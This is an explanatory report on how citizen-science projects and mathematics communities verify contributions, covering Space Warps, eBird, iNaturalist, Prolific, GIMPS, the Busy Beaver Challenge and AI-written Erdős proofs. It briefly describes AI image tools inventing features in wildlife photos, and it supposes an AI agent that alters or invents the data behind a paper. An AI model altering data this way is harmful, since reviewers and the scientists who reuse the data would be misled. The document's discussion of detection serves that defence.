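Marshall and colleagues expected about 100 lenses in 430,000 tiles, so they gave every tile a starting probability of 2 in 10,000 of containing a lens. If every volunteer is right 90% of the time, both on tiles with a lens and on tiles without one, then one "lens" vote raises the probability to 0.0002 × 0.9 / (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.1), or 0.18%. Each further "lens" vote multiplies the odds by nine.

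| "Lens" votes in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a lens | 0.02% | 0.18% | 1.6% | 13% | 57% | 92% | 99.1% |

A tile became a candidate when its probability of containing a lens passed 95%, which took six "lens" votes from volunteers who were right 90% of the time. It would take eleven if they were right only 75% of the time. The software rejected a tile once its probability fell below 1 in 10 million, which took only four "no lens" votes from the 90% volunteers. Since almost every tile has no lens, quick rejection saves most of the work.

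Newcomers start with both figures at one-half. A volunteer with those figures has no effect on P, because their votes are no better than coin tosses. Someone who always gives the wrong answer is as useful as someone who is always right, because the software comes to treat each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

A recent version of the software also keeps early luck from inflating a beginner's score. It adds one to the number of right answers and two to the number of planted images seen, according to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026). A volunteer who has spotted eight of nine simulated lenses therefore scores 9/11, or 82%, instead of 8/9, or 89%.

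In the first search, volunteers' votes, weighted by reliability, recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with equal weights, the share stayed below 80%, and in the harder second round it stayed below 60%.

### What the first search produced

The first round reduced the 430,000 tiles to 3,381 candidates. In a second round, volunteers re-examined these candidates alongside fainter simulated lenses and empty fields that people had mistaken for lenses in the first round. Marshall and colleagues expected the resulting sample to be over 90% complete and 30% pure, meaning that it would include over 90% of the survey's lenses and that 30% of its candidates would be real. With about 90 lenses in the survey, that would mean roughly 80 real lenses among 270 candidates.

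So volunteers cut the number of images by a factor of more than a thousand and, on this estimate, lost only a tenth of the lenses. Experts still had to sort the remaining images. *SPACE WARPS*, the companion paper (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015), reports that three experts graded 665 images and picked out 59 new candidates, 29 of which they considered promising.

The probabilities were far too high. If they had been accurate, more than 3,200 of the 3,381 first-round candidates (at least 95%) would have contained lenses, but the whole survey was expected to contain only about 90.

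The choice of empty fields probably explains much of this. For the first round, the organisers left out anything that resembled a lens, such as a merging pair of galaxies or a prominent spiral arm, so volunteers earned high scores for rejecting easy images. The software then relied on those scores when the same people voted on lookalikes. It also multiplied the votes together as if the errors were independent, although a spiral arm that fools one person is likely to fool others. The 95% figure was therefore misleading. Marshall and colleagues accepted more false candidates in order to miss fewer lenses, and used the second round to remove them.

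### Easy and hard test items

The simulated lenses were also easier to spot than real ones, because the organisers had removed those that would be difficult to see. More and colleagues checked the search against 59 real lenses already known in the same part of the sky. Volunteers found 39 of them (66%) in the first round, compared with more than 90% of the simulated ones. Most of the real lenses they missed were faint and lay close to a bright galaxy. The 66% figure may be too high, because the project's discussion forum labelled the known lenses and volunteers could read it before they voted.

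*Crowdsourced lens finding with Space Warps* (Sonnenfeld, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a later search that measured the effect of difficulty directly. Nearly 6,000 volunteers examined about 300,000 galaxies in images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. This time the organisers kept the difficult simulations. They sorted about 12,000 simulated lenses into easy and hard, using a rule based on the size and brightness of the lensed images. Volunteers' votes gave 90% of the easy lenses a probability above one-half of being a lens, but did so for only a third of the hard ones.

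The organisers could have reported either figure as the volunteers' success rate, depending on which lenses they planted. Sonnenfeld and colleagues say that without a realistic simulated population, it was difficult to estimate how many of the real lenses their search had found.

The organisers improved the empty fields, the training images with no lens, by using about 3,800 galaxies that a lens-finding program had wrongly picked out. This let volunteers practise on convincing lookalikes. The volunteers' votes produced 1,577 candidates. Experts judged 597 of them to be at least possible lenses, but only 14 to be definite.

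Some of the hard lenses were impossible for anyone to see, and the organisers feared that constant messages about failure would discourage people. The site therefore showed congratulations when volunteers marked a hard lens and nothing when they missed one.

### The forum and the red arcs

In the first search, volunteers could read other people's opinions on an image's forum page before voting. Marshall and colleagues acknowledged that the votes might not be strictly independent, and they could not tell who had read the forum. They accepted this because volunteers learned from one another. If six people vote "lens" after reading the same confident comment, the software still raises the probability to 99.1%, even though the votes reflect only one opinion.

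For the Hyper Suprime-Cam search, the organisers changed the forum button so that it submitted a volunteer's vote before opening the forum. Volunteers could still discuss, but nobody could change a vote after submitting it, which kept the votes separate from the discussion.

The forum also recovered lenses that the vote had rejected. The vote had lowered one probable lens to a probability of about 1 in 90,000, well below its starting value, and it was kept only because a single volunteer pointed it out. Sonnenfeld and colleagues sorted through thousands of images flagged on the forum and added 264 candidates to the list for expert grading. The vote had already caught most of the good ones.

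Some of the most interesting lenses were unlike the training examples. Most simulated lenses had blue arcs, because most galaxies seen through lenses are blue. Volunteers in an early Space Warps search nevertheless found a red arc. *The Red Radio Ring* (Geach, More and colleagues, 2015) describes its source, an extremely bright infrared galaxy. The first survey produced another candidate with a red arc. Evidently people who learn from blue examples can recognise a lens in a different colour.

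Volunteers don't always recognise unfamiliar kinds of gravitational lens. Sonnenfeld and colleagues show two probable lenses with red background galaxies. Volunteers missed one in the vote, though one of them later flagged it on the forum. The paper suggests that the mostly blue training set may have left people unprepared. The lens-finding program missed both because it was designed to discard red arcs. Volunteers were more flexible than the program, but these are only a few cases, and nobody measured how often people recognise a kind of lens they have never seen.

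### When the answer key is an opinion

Space Warps has since become the middle stage of a much larger search with the Euclid space telescope. Neural networks score 68 million objects, volunteers examine about 300,000 of them, and researchers inspect some 30,000, yielding about 15,000 good candidates. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (2026) credits 6,975 volunteers and 67 experts. Holloway and colleagues estimate that the search found 73% of the definite lenses but only 34% of the definite and probable ones together, so the lenses it misses are still mostly ambiguous cases.

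Researchers assign these grades by looking at images, and they disagree. In one project, volunteers graded candidate lenses and were shown researchers' grades for some of them. One training image had the official grade "possible", although 40% of the researchers had called it "probable" and 10% had said it was not a lens. In *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) treat the researchers' combined grade as the truth because they have nothing better. They hope to replace it when a planned survey measures the distances of 10,000 lenses, which would confirm many of them physically.

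By this standard, one researcher's grade was worth only 1.9 volunteers' grades, even though the volunteers had learned from just a tutorial and a few dozen examples. The ratio is low partly because the researchers differed among themselves, which made any one of them easier to match. Experts also disagreed when counting animals in the Serengeti photographs. They agreed with one another on the number in 74% of photographs, and the volunteers' median count agreed with the experts in 75%.

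One remedy is to test the experts too. For an earlier Euclid search, 61 astronomers graded 8,132 images. The organisers mixed in simulated lenses to learn which kinds the astronomers were likely to miss (*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A*, 2025).

### A new result as a rare animal

An amateur's claim to have refuted an old conjecture is like a volunteer's report of an aardwolf in a photograph, because true cases are rare, few checkers have seen one, and the person reporting it very much wants it to be real. The Serengeti results suggest that a checking system could be right 98% of the time on ordinary material and still do badly on such claims.

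The hard lenses correspond to subtle flaws. The forum described earlier receives 980 wrong results and 20 right ones. If it tests its reviewer with planted errors and the reviewer catches 90% of them, the forum will expect 98 wrong results to pass. But if the real errors are as hard to see as the hard lenses, and the reviewer catches only a third of them, about 653 will pass, and only 3% of the accepted results will be right instead of 16%. Nobody knows whether errors in AI-assisted papers follow the same pattern as faint arcs. But a model that writes fluently and has already checked its own work will probably have removed many of the obvious errors, and those that remain would be harder to spot than a flaw someone planted in a hurry.

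The organisers of Space Warps improved their set of empty fields by collecting images that had already fooled volunteers or software. A forum could get better test items in a similar way, by using real submissions that reviewers accepted and someone later refuted. These would more closely resemble the errors that reviewers miss, but the forum would have to keep replacing them because AI models may learn published examples. Such tests would still provide little information about kinds of error that nobody has yet discovered.

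Disagreement can also help a forum decide what an expert should read first. If two checkers accept a proof and a third objects to one step, the expert can start with that step. Agreement is a weaker reason to skip the expert, particularly when the claim is surprising and the checkers may share an AI model. The Serengeti project's accuracy on images where volunteers mostly agreed came from thousands of people looking at mostly ordinary animals, and there is no comparable record for a new theorem.

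A forum can easily copy the order of voting and discussion by having reviewers give a verdict before they see anyone else's and discuss the result afterwards. It also needs a way for one person to reopen a rejected case, because a correct but unusual argument may lose the vote, as the red lens did. However, each reopened case takes expert time.

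## Surveys and audits of working wildlife-recording projects

In Snapshot Serengeti and Space Warps, the organisers had every image before volunteers saw it, so they could have experts look at the same images or plant known cases among them. Most wildlife recording instead begins when a person sees a plant or animal outdoors and sends in a report, so organisers can't plant known cases for people to identify.

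### What projects say they do

Most of these projects rely on experts to check their data. *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science* (Wiggins, Newman and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of mostly North American projects, nearly all of which collected field observations. Of the 60 projects that answered the question about quality control, 46 (77%) had experts review the data. In 14 (23%), several participants repeated or rated the same work, and two (3%) tested participants on items with known answers. All 11 projects that used software to pick out unusual reports also used expert review. The percentages are rough, because about 840 emails produced only 63 complete surveys.

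The typical project was small, with a median of one paid full-time post and a budget of $35,000 a year. The organiser of a project this small may know every contributor, and several said this was why they trusted the data. Wiggins and colleagues find this reason understandable but scientifically weak.

Ten years later, Baker, Drury and colleagues, in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, examined 259 wildlife-recording schemes that had featured in published research. They searched papers and websites for descriptions of how each scheme checked its records, and found them for only 142. Of these, 118 (83%) used experts, 24 (17%) relied on agreement among participants and 14 (10%) used software. Every scheme that used software also checked some records another way. Scientists who want to reuse data from the other 117 schemes may have no easy way to learn whether anyone has checked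 it.

Expert review became the default partly because an expert can consider many things at once. Someone who knows the beetles of one region can consider whether a reported species lives there, whether it is active in that month, which other species it resembles, and whether the contributor has confused them before. Few schemes have a written procedure that covers all of this. Baker and colleagues found 105 schemes that used information about the species and 86 that used the place or date of the record, but only 13 that used the recorder's expertise, although they suspect that individual experts often take it into account.

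Of the 259 schemes, 183 accepted sightings without a photograph, recording or specimen. An expert can judge whether such a sighting is plausible, but can't check whether it is true.

The work also grows with every new record. At least 33 of the schemes had collected more than a million records each. At one minute per record, a million records would take one person working full-time about ten years to check. Baker and colleagues recommend that software or community agreement settle most records and that experts see only the ones these methods flag.

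Software has become better at the first stage. The Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* reports that in a 2026 evaluation, the image classifier on iRecord, a British recording website, did better than in 2022 on the vast majority of groups. Its accuracy for moths was 92% averaged across images but 80% averaged across species, probably because it had seen few training pictures of some species. The Serengeti volunteers were also less accurate on unfamiliar animals than they were on average.

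### eBird's filters

eBird already works much as Baker and colleagues recommend.

1. A birdwatcher submits a checklist with a place, a date and a count for each species.
2. Software compares each count with a limit that local experts have set for that species, region and time of year.
3. If the count is above the limit, or nobody expects the species there at all, the software flags the record and asks the birdwatcher for details.
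4. A volunteer reviewer for the region reads the details, looks at any photograph or recording, and may write to the birdwatcher.
5. If the reviewer accepts the record, it joins the public data. Otherwise it stays on the birdwatcher's own list and out of the public results.

The weakness is in the second step. If somebody mistakes one common sparrow for another, the count is usually still within the limit, so the software doesn't flag the record and no reviewer reads it. If 100,000 records arrive and the filter flags 1.3% of them, as Project FeederWatch's did, reviewers read 1,300. If 2% of the other 98,700 are wrong, nearly 2,000 errors enter the database without review, and better reviewers would not reduce that number.

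Some records pass the filters even though they look implausible to a person. A paper by Xinming Du, discussed in the iNaturalist forum thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, examined eBird records from Brazil. The harpy eagle depends on continuous rainforest, and between 2017 and 2020 eBird had no records of it from municipalities with less than 5% forest cover. Several later appeared in municipalities with less than 2%, and the filters flagged none of them. New pairings of a rare species with a barely forested municipality rose 20%, from 262 a year to 315.

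Du connects the rise with the spread of AI tools. The forum's users raised strong objections. Most eBird records need no photograph, so someone inventing an eagle sighting would have little reason to generate one. One user pointed out that, to support the argument, Du would need to check how many of the doubtful records had photographs. New and inexperienced users could also have caused the increase. According to an eBird reviewer in Brazil, visitors often start a checklist at their hotel and leave it running while they drive to distant forests, so the records could be of real eagles with the wrong location.

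The evidence for faked pictures is therefore thin, but Du's examples suggest that the filters have a gap. If software checks only a limit set for a whole region, it may accept an eagle that lives in just one part of that region, even when the checklist comes from a cattle pasture.

### Agreement on iNaturalist

iNaturalist relies on its users more than on appointed reviewers. People post photographs or sound recordings of living things, and anyone can suggest what they show. A record with a date, a place and usable evidence starts as "Needs ID". It becomes "Research Grade" once it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species. Records that fail the basic requirements are "casual".

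The observer's own identification counts towards the two needed for Research Grade, so one other person can be enough. If that person is wrong and the observer just clicks "agree", the record can reach Research Grade on one person's mistaken opinion. One experienced identifier, commenting on iNaturalist's plan for testing its data, guessed that such cases account for 80% to 90% of wrong Research Grade records, but nobody has measured this. Another user replied that observers often can confirm a name once somebody has suggested it, because checking a name is easier than coming up with one.

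The two-thirds rule gives a later expert some power to correct mistakes. If two people have agreed on the wrong species, one dissenting vote lowers their share to exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, and the record loses its grade. If three have agreed, one dissenting vote lowers the share only to three-quarters, so the record keeps its grade until a second person dissents. If an observer enters a wrong name and then leaves the site, it takes three correct votes to outweigh that name. These corrections depend on an expert opening the record, and people have less reason to open one already labelled "Research Grade".

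### Auditing a random sample

iNaturalist has tested its labels by auditing records at random, including ones that nobody had questioned. In January 2024 it drew 1,000 records and looked for up to five validators for each. A validator had to have made at least three "improving identifications" of the species or group in question, which means being the first to suggest a name that others later supported.

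Validators gave the most precise identification they could. The organisers counted a matching or more precise name as agreement. They counted a different species as disagreement, along with any broader name given because the validator said the evidence did not support the original. If a validator could only offer a broader name and had no view on the original, they counted the record as uncertain.

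In iNaturalist's first experiment, 887 of the 1,232 people invited took part, and each record received four validations on average. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, validators confirmed 95% of the 534 Research Grade records, rejected 2% and left 3% uncertain. Across the whole sample, including casual records, 87% were correct. In an earlier iNaturalist trial, 88% of 1,156 expert identifications matched the existing name.

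The 13 rejected Research Grade records contained three kinds of mistake. Eight had the wrong name. Three had a more exact name than the picture could support. The other two combined photographs of different organisms, so no single name could be right. From those two cases in a sample of 1,000, iNaturalist estimated that the site had about 350,000 such records, and it added a vote that lets users take them out of the data.

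The second experiment, in February 2024, required validators to have identified the species on the same continent. It found that 97% of Research Grade records and 79% of "Needs ID" records were correct. The agreement rule can't be credited with the whole difference. Almost everyone recognises a mallard, so it gets its second vote quickly, while a difficult beetle may wait for years. Easy records would therefore make up much of the Research Grade group even if the votes corrected no errors.

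iNaturalist's combined results from the first two experiments show how quickly a random sample runs out when the question becomes specific.

| Research Grade records | Number checked | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Fungi | 19 | 95% | 74% to 100% |
| African insects with fewer than 1,000 records of their kind | 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |

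The organisers then increased the sample to 10,000. In the fourth experiment, in May 2024, they matched validators to records by country where they could, and Research Grade accuracy was again 95%. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports that the four experiments had by then covered 12,464 Research Grade records. The samples of rare species were still too small for confident estimates, and the organisers concluded that they would probably have to sample those species deliberately. A forum could likewise check a much larger share of startling AI-assisted claims than of other submissions.

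### Who validates the validators

With 12,464 records, chance alone would move an estimate of 95% by only about 0.4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the validators were right, which this margin does not include.

iNaturalist looked for signs of trouble in cases where several validators examined the same record. They contradicted one another on 1.6% of records in the first experiment and 1.2% in the second. But they could see the existing identification and each other's answers. The organisers acknowledged that this might hide some disagreement, and argued that validators' mistakes could as easily lower the accuracy estimate as raise it. That seems optimistic. A person who sees a plausible name beside a blurred photograph is more likely to accept it than to come up with it alone, so errors in the existing names would tend to survive.

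Suppose that 6% of Research Grade records are wrong and that validators, influenced by the name on the screen, accept a third of those. The audit would then find an error rate of 4%. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 6%.

The way validators qualified is a related problem. They had earned their three improving identifications by suggesting names that other iNaturalist users accepted. If a whole community confuses two similar species, people who share the confusion can still qualify to judge records of those species. Three is also a low threshold, and the organisers remarked that somebody could reach it by labelling 1,000 unknown records "honey bee" and being right three times by luck.

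Some users defended letting validators see the earlier names, since specialists who review museum specimens also read the old labels. That is sensible when the aim is to get each name right. Another commenter proposed a better test for measuring how often names are wrong, in which two groups would review the same difficult records but only one would see earlier identifications and computer suggestions. The difference between the groups would show how much validators defer to what they see. Forums could test their own reviewers the same way, by hiding an AI checker's verdict from half of them.

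### Pictures that AI has altered

iNaturalist's users vote on which species a picture shows. They normally take for granted that the picture is a record of something real, and image generators have made that less safe.

Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, has documented two AI-generated images of mantises there. The first mantis had impossible anatomy. The second, described in Anderson's *Synthetic Species in Practice* (2026), was much more convincing. Its uploader claimed to have found it in a Malaysian forest, and it looked like a dead leaf mantis, an insect that resembles a withered leaf. According to Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code*, Anderson noticed that its head, antennae and body pattern were unlike any he had seen. iNaturalist has since removed the second image. In *Synthetic Species* (2026), Anderson argued that the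 body that governs animals' scientific names should ban AI-generated images from taxonomy. Forum users observed that he publishes his articles in what seems to be his own journal, which is a fair reason for caution about his wider warnings.

A specialist also caught a fake picture of a willow tit, a small bird that is extremely rare in north-east Scotland. The picture, which showed the bird at a feeder, excited birdwatchers in November 2025, but Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, saw that the feet and beak were deformed. In both cases, somebody with unusual knowledge happened to look closely at an image that no procedure had sent them.

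Retouched photographs are probably a bigger problem than invented ones, because the people who retouch them mean no harm. A photographer in central Brazil asked an AI tool to make a picture of an epaulet oriole, a common local bird, "look better". The tool gave the bird features of a red-winged blackbird, a North American species, and the picture went onto iNaturalist as the first record of that species in Brazil. Lees and his colleagues, who discuss the danger in a 2026 commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, reproduced the effect by giving Google's Gemini 3 a real photograph of an epaulet oriole and the same vague request. They expect the result to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers.

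Ryan writes that the false blackbird "was detected" and hidden, but does not explain how. Voting on the species would probably not have been enough, because the altered picture looks like a red-winged blackbird and even a hundred careful, independent experts could all give the same wrong answer. The location was a much better clue. A filter like eBird's would flag a North American bird in central Brazil for a reviewer, who could ask for the original file. But if the tool had turned the oriole into another local species, the location would not have raised suspicion.

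Smaller AI edits to photographs are harder to notice. eBird gives the example of an AI tool that "enhanced" a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow. The tool removed the food from the bird's bill, drew a new lower bill in its place and added a dark stripe that this species does not have.

Nobody knows how common such images are. The Next Web reports that researchers have found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Brazilian site WikiAves and the Macaulay Library, which stores eBird's photographs and recordings. iNaturalist users have flagged about 1,400 of the site's more than 610 million images for AI use, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. That is about one in 436,000, but it excludes any images that users missed. Users of the iNaturalist forum have seen obviously stolen photographs receive several identifications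 before anyone questioned their source.

### New rules for evidence

Both platforms now have rules about editing. iNaturalist rejects AI upscaling and generative fill, in which software invents part of a picture. If users vote that a picture does not accurately show the organism or scene, the record drops to casual grade. A user explains in another forum thread, *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, that anyone can also flag an image as artificially generated, which hides it.

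eBird's curators use two tags. "Over-edited" marks a real photograph or recording that somebody has processed too heavily, and it stays public with the warning attached. "Artificial" covers media that AI has largely generated or that no longer reliably show the animal, and these disappear from public view. Contributors who keep uploading artificial images can lose public display of all their records. eBird would rather have a blurred original than a sharp picture with invented feathers, and suggests a written description or a sketch made on the spot when there is no photograph.

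These rules should help with well-meaning photographers, who can stop once they know the risk. They do much less against someone who intends to deceive, because enforcement still starts when a person notices something odd. eBird warns on its page that curators would find the altered sparrow very hard to detect.

Users on the iNaturalist forum describe more promising checks, which look beyond the picture. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, one user says that if a mushroom was photographed in the wrong season, they check the account's other records for contradictions, such as impossible journeys between sightings. They stay undecided about a surprising record until it is independently confirmed. Camera data stored in the file offers weaker protection, since free tools can copy it from one picture to another. A newer standard called C2PA attaches a tamper-evident record of a file's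 origin and edits. Another user says that iNaturalist removes this record on upload, so photographers must keep the original file as proof.

An AI agent that alters or invents some of the data behind a paper creates a problem much like that of the retouched oriole. Reviewers who read only the paper will see a consistent argument, and adding more reviewers will not reveal the change. They need the raw data and a record of what the software did to it, just as someone checking the oriole needs the original photograph.

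### Answers that passed as human work

Paid online studies also use many untrained contributors, and some submit a chatbot's answers when researchers usually want their own. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often this happens on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They obtained ChatGPT histories and work records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and compared the times of their chats with the times of 712,930 submissions. They then used a language model to classify whether the chats had supplied or shaped an answer. Its classifications agreed reasonably well with those of human judges on a test set of 100 submissions.

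ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026, yet 68% of the people had used it at least once. The true rate could be higher, since most of them also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. It could also be lower, since the sample did not include people who rarely use ChatGPT.

The existing checks caught almost none of the AI-assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of them for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. Among the AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, and researchers approved and paid for all 60. Prolific offers a detector for AI-written text, but it covers only open-ended answers, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions included ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed responses. Test questions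 with known answers would be a poor substitute, because a chatbot can often answer them correctly.

Many researchers probably pay for any complete submission and exclude doubtful ones later, so an approved payment doesn't prove that a researcher looked for AI and missed it. An AI-assisted answer isn't always harmful or forbidden either. But when the aim is to learn what people think, a chatbot's opinion is wrong data, however sensible it sounds. Of the assisted submissions, 55% included AI content for a subjective or personal question.

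The most useful finding for quality control is that just 21 of the 408 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 1% to 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend judging workers by their record across many studies as well as checking individual answers. Prolific has about 1,700 past submissions per person in this sample, but a forum has no record for an amateur who arrives with a first paper.

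## Case reports from mathematics, where a computer can check the result

A newcomer's lack of a track record matters less when others can check the submission itself. This is possible more often in mathematics than in most fields, and volunteers relied on such checks long before language models could write proofs.

### Running every test twice

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) assigns numbers of the form 2^p − 1 to volunteers, whose computers test whether the numbers are prime. A test can run for days or years, and one hardware fault can make the result wrong. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, a first test used to have a 1% or 2% chance of missing a new prime. Almost every number tested turns out not to be prime, so a missed prime would have looked like any other result.

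GIMPS therefore ran every test again on a different machine. Each computer sent in the last 64 binary digits of its final number, and the project repeated the test until two runs matched, then accepted the result. Two unrelated faults would produce the same 64 digits about once in 18 billion billion cases, so a match was much stronger evidence than two volunteers both identifying an animal as an impala.

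A bug in the software could still have caused the same error in both runs. To prevent this, the program shifted the starting number by a random amount each time, so a bug would affect different data in each run and almost certainly produce different wrong answers. GIMPS thus made the errors independent, which is hard to do with people or chatbots.

The drawback was that a second run took as long as the first, and GIMPS usually did it about eight years later.

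### A test that checks itself

In 2018 GIMPS switched to an initial test that can detect its own hardware errors. To check 2^7 − 1 = 127, the test starts with 3 and squares it seven times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 127. The remainders are 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124 and 9. If 127 is prime, the last remainder must be 9, as it is here. A few composite numbers also pass, so GIMPS confirms any apparent prime with a different test, on different software and hardware.

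Robert Gerbicz found a way to check the intermediate numbers against one another. In this example, the starting number and every second remainder after it are 3, 81 and 71. Squaring one of these twice gives the next, so multiplying 3 by 81 and squaring the product twice should give the same remainder as 81 × 71. Multiplying that by 3 should then give the same remainder as the product of all three numbers, and both calculations do give 108. If the computer had got 85 instead of 84 at the third squaring, the next number would have been 113 instead of 71. The product of the three would then have left a remainder of 27, which doesn't match 108.

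With checkpoints 1,000 squarings apart and one comparison every million squarings, the check adds about 2,000 multiplications to each million squarings, or 0.2%. GIMPS puts the reliability of a test with this check above 99.999%. But the volunteer's own computer does the checking, so the project still needed second runs to guard against software bugs and forged results.

### A proof file instead of a second run

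The cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak's method made even those second runs unnecessary. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring 3 four times gives 71, and also submits the halfway number, 81. This splits the claim into two shorter ones, that two squarings turn 3 into 81 and that two more turn 81 into 71. Checking both separately would save no work, so the checker merges them.

1. Pick a random number, say 5, after the volunteer has committed to the halfway number.
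2. Multiply 3^5 by 81, which leaves a remainder of 125.
3. Multiply 81^5 by 71, which leaves a remainder of 16.
4. Square 125 twice. If both claims are true, the result has to be 16, and it is.

The checker now has two squarings to do instead of four. With numbers of realistic size, a false halfway number would pass the check for hardly any choice of the random number. The checker can split the merged claim again, and each split halves the remaining squarings. After eight splits, 1 in 256 of the squarings remains, or about 0.4%. GIMPS puts the actual work of checking at about 0.5% of a second run.

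Since 2020 the software has produced a file of these halfway numbers with each result. The file is a certificate that can be used to catch a wrong result equally well whether it came from a faulty processor, a bug or a volunteer who invented an answer to climb the rankings. Checking a thousand first tests now takes about as much extra computing as running five tests, instead of the thousand repeats it used to require.

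### 181 million small machines

Pietrzak's method suits a long calculation that repeats one operation. The members of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project, had the messier task of determining the behaviour of 181,385,789 different programs.

Each program is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a short table of rules. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number S(5) is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record required showing that every other such machine either stops within that many steps or never stops.

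Running the machines is not enough to show that they never stop, because a machine still running might stop later. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes one that settles into its endless loop only after more than 10^51 steps.

Earlier attempts had been very hard to verify. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that left 43 machines unsettled, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In 2008 another researcher reported that only 100 machines remained unsettled after 900 proofs by hand. Blanchard and colleagues could find neither his code nor those proofs.

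Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022, and hundreds of people joined. Most had no academic affiliation and were students or worked in software, and some stayed anonymous. They wrote "deciders", programs that each recognise one kind of endless behaviour. The project accepted a decider only if it passed two checks:

- Another contributor had to write the program again independently and get matching results.
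- Somebody had to supply a written proof that the method was correct.

Rewriting a program exposes coding mistakes but not a wrong idea that both programmers share, which the written proof is meant to catch.

Some weak points remained. People could misread a written proof, and the result depended on the list of machines being complete. No decider could settle 13 of the machines, so each of those needed its own long and error-prone argument. Contributors began moving parts of the work into proof assistants in 2022, but most of them thought that listing all the machines inside one would take too much computing. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys surprised the group with a complete proof in the proof assistant Coq. mxdys had built on two years of the group's work and added new methods. A laptop could check the first version in about 13 hours.

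The Coq proof made the earlier cross-checks obsolete, and readers can accept the result without knowing who mxdys is. The proof runs to about 38,000 lines, including imported parts, but a reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only the 121 that state the theorem and define its terms. Blanchard and colleagues say that reading those lines takes no expertise in Coq. Specialists also worked to make sure that the proof did not exploit a bug in Coq.

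### A proof from a single prompt

Neither project depended on AI. The Erdős problems show what happens when amateurs submit proofs that a language model has written.

Liam Price's best-known result, on Problem 1196, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(n × ln n) for every number n in it. The example scores about 0.91. The set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved this in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis. Erdős also conjectured that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman had tried to prove that too but got stuck.

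Price knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model's answer to a single prompt looked right, and he sent it to Kevin Barreto, who thought it might be important and alerted specialists.

Lichtman described the raw proof as "actually quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant, but it contained a good idea. Previous attempts had all started with the same sequence of moves, while the model used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had tried on this problem. Lichtman and Terence Tao shortened the proof to bring out this idea, which they expect to use elsewhere. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes Lichtman as saying that the argument belonged in "The Book",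 Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. Price and Barreto became co-authors of the resulting paper.

The experts therefore had to decipher the result as well as confirm it. They did so because Barreto recognised what it was and knew whom to ask, and few amateurs have a friend who can do that.

Barreto and Price, who had relied on software for an earlier result, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January 2026, and Barreto had the AI tool Aristotle verify the logic. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody could find an earlier proof, but Barreto later stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work, which checking the logic would not reveal.

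### When everyone submits at once

First Proof, a public trial in February 2026, showed how hard it is to scale up this kind of expert attention. Eleven mathematicians chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published, and gave the public about a week to solve them with AI. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that claimed solutions flooded the organisers' inboxes within days. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a model will produce a confident answer 90% of the time. Many entrants could not tell whether their solutions were right, so the organisers had to check every one.

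Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked over many of the circulating proofs and found them largely bogus, though he thought a few might be correct. This was a quick impression of an unknown sample, so it doesn't give an error rate, and the models of that month are now old. Like the amateurs, the companies had trouble checking their proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems and acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

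For a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that thirty referees reviewed 39 answers without knowing who had written them, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Each answer had two or three referees, so the ten problems required between 78 and 117 reviews. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system, and an open call would bring in far more than 39 answers.

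### From 700 problems to 13 answers

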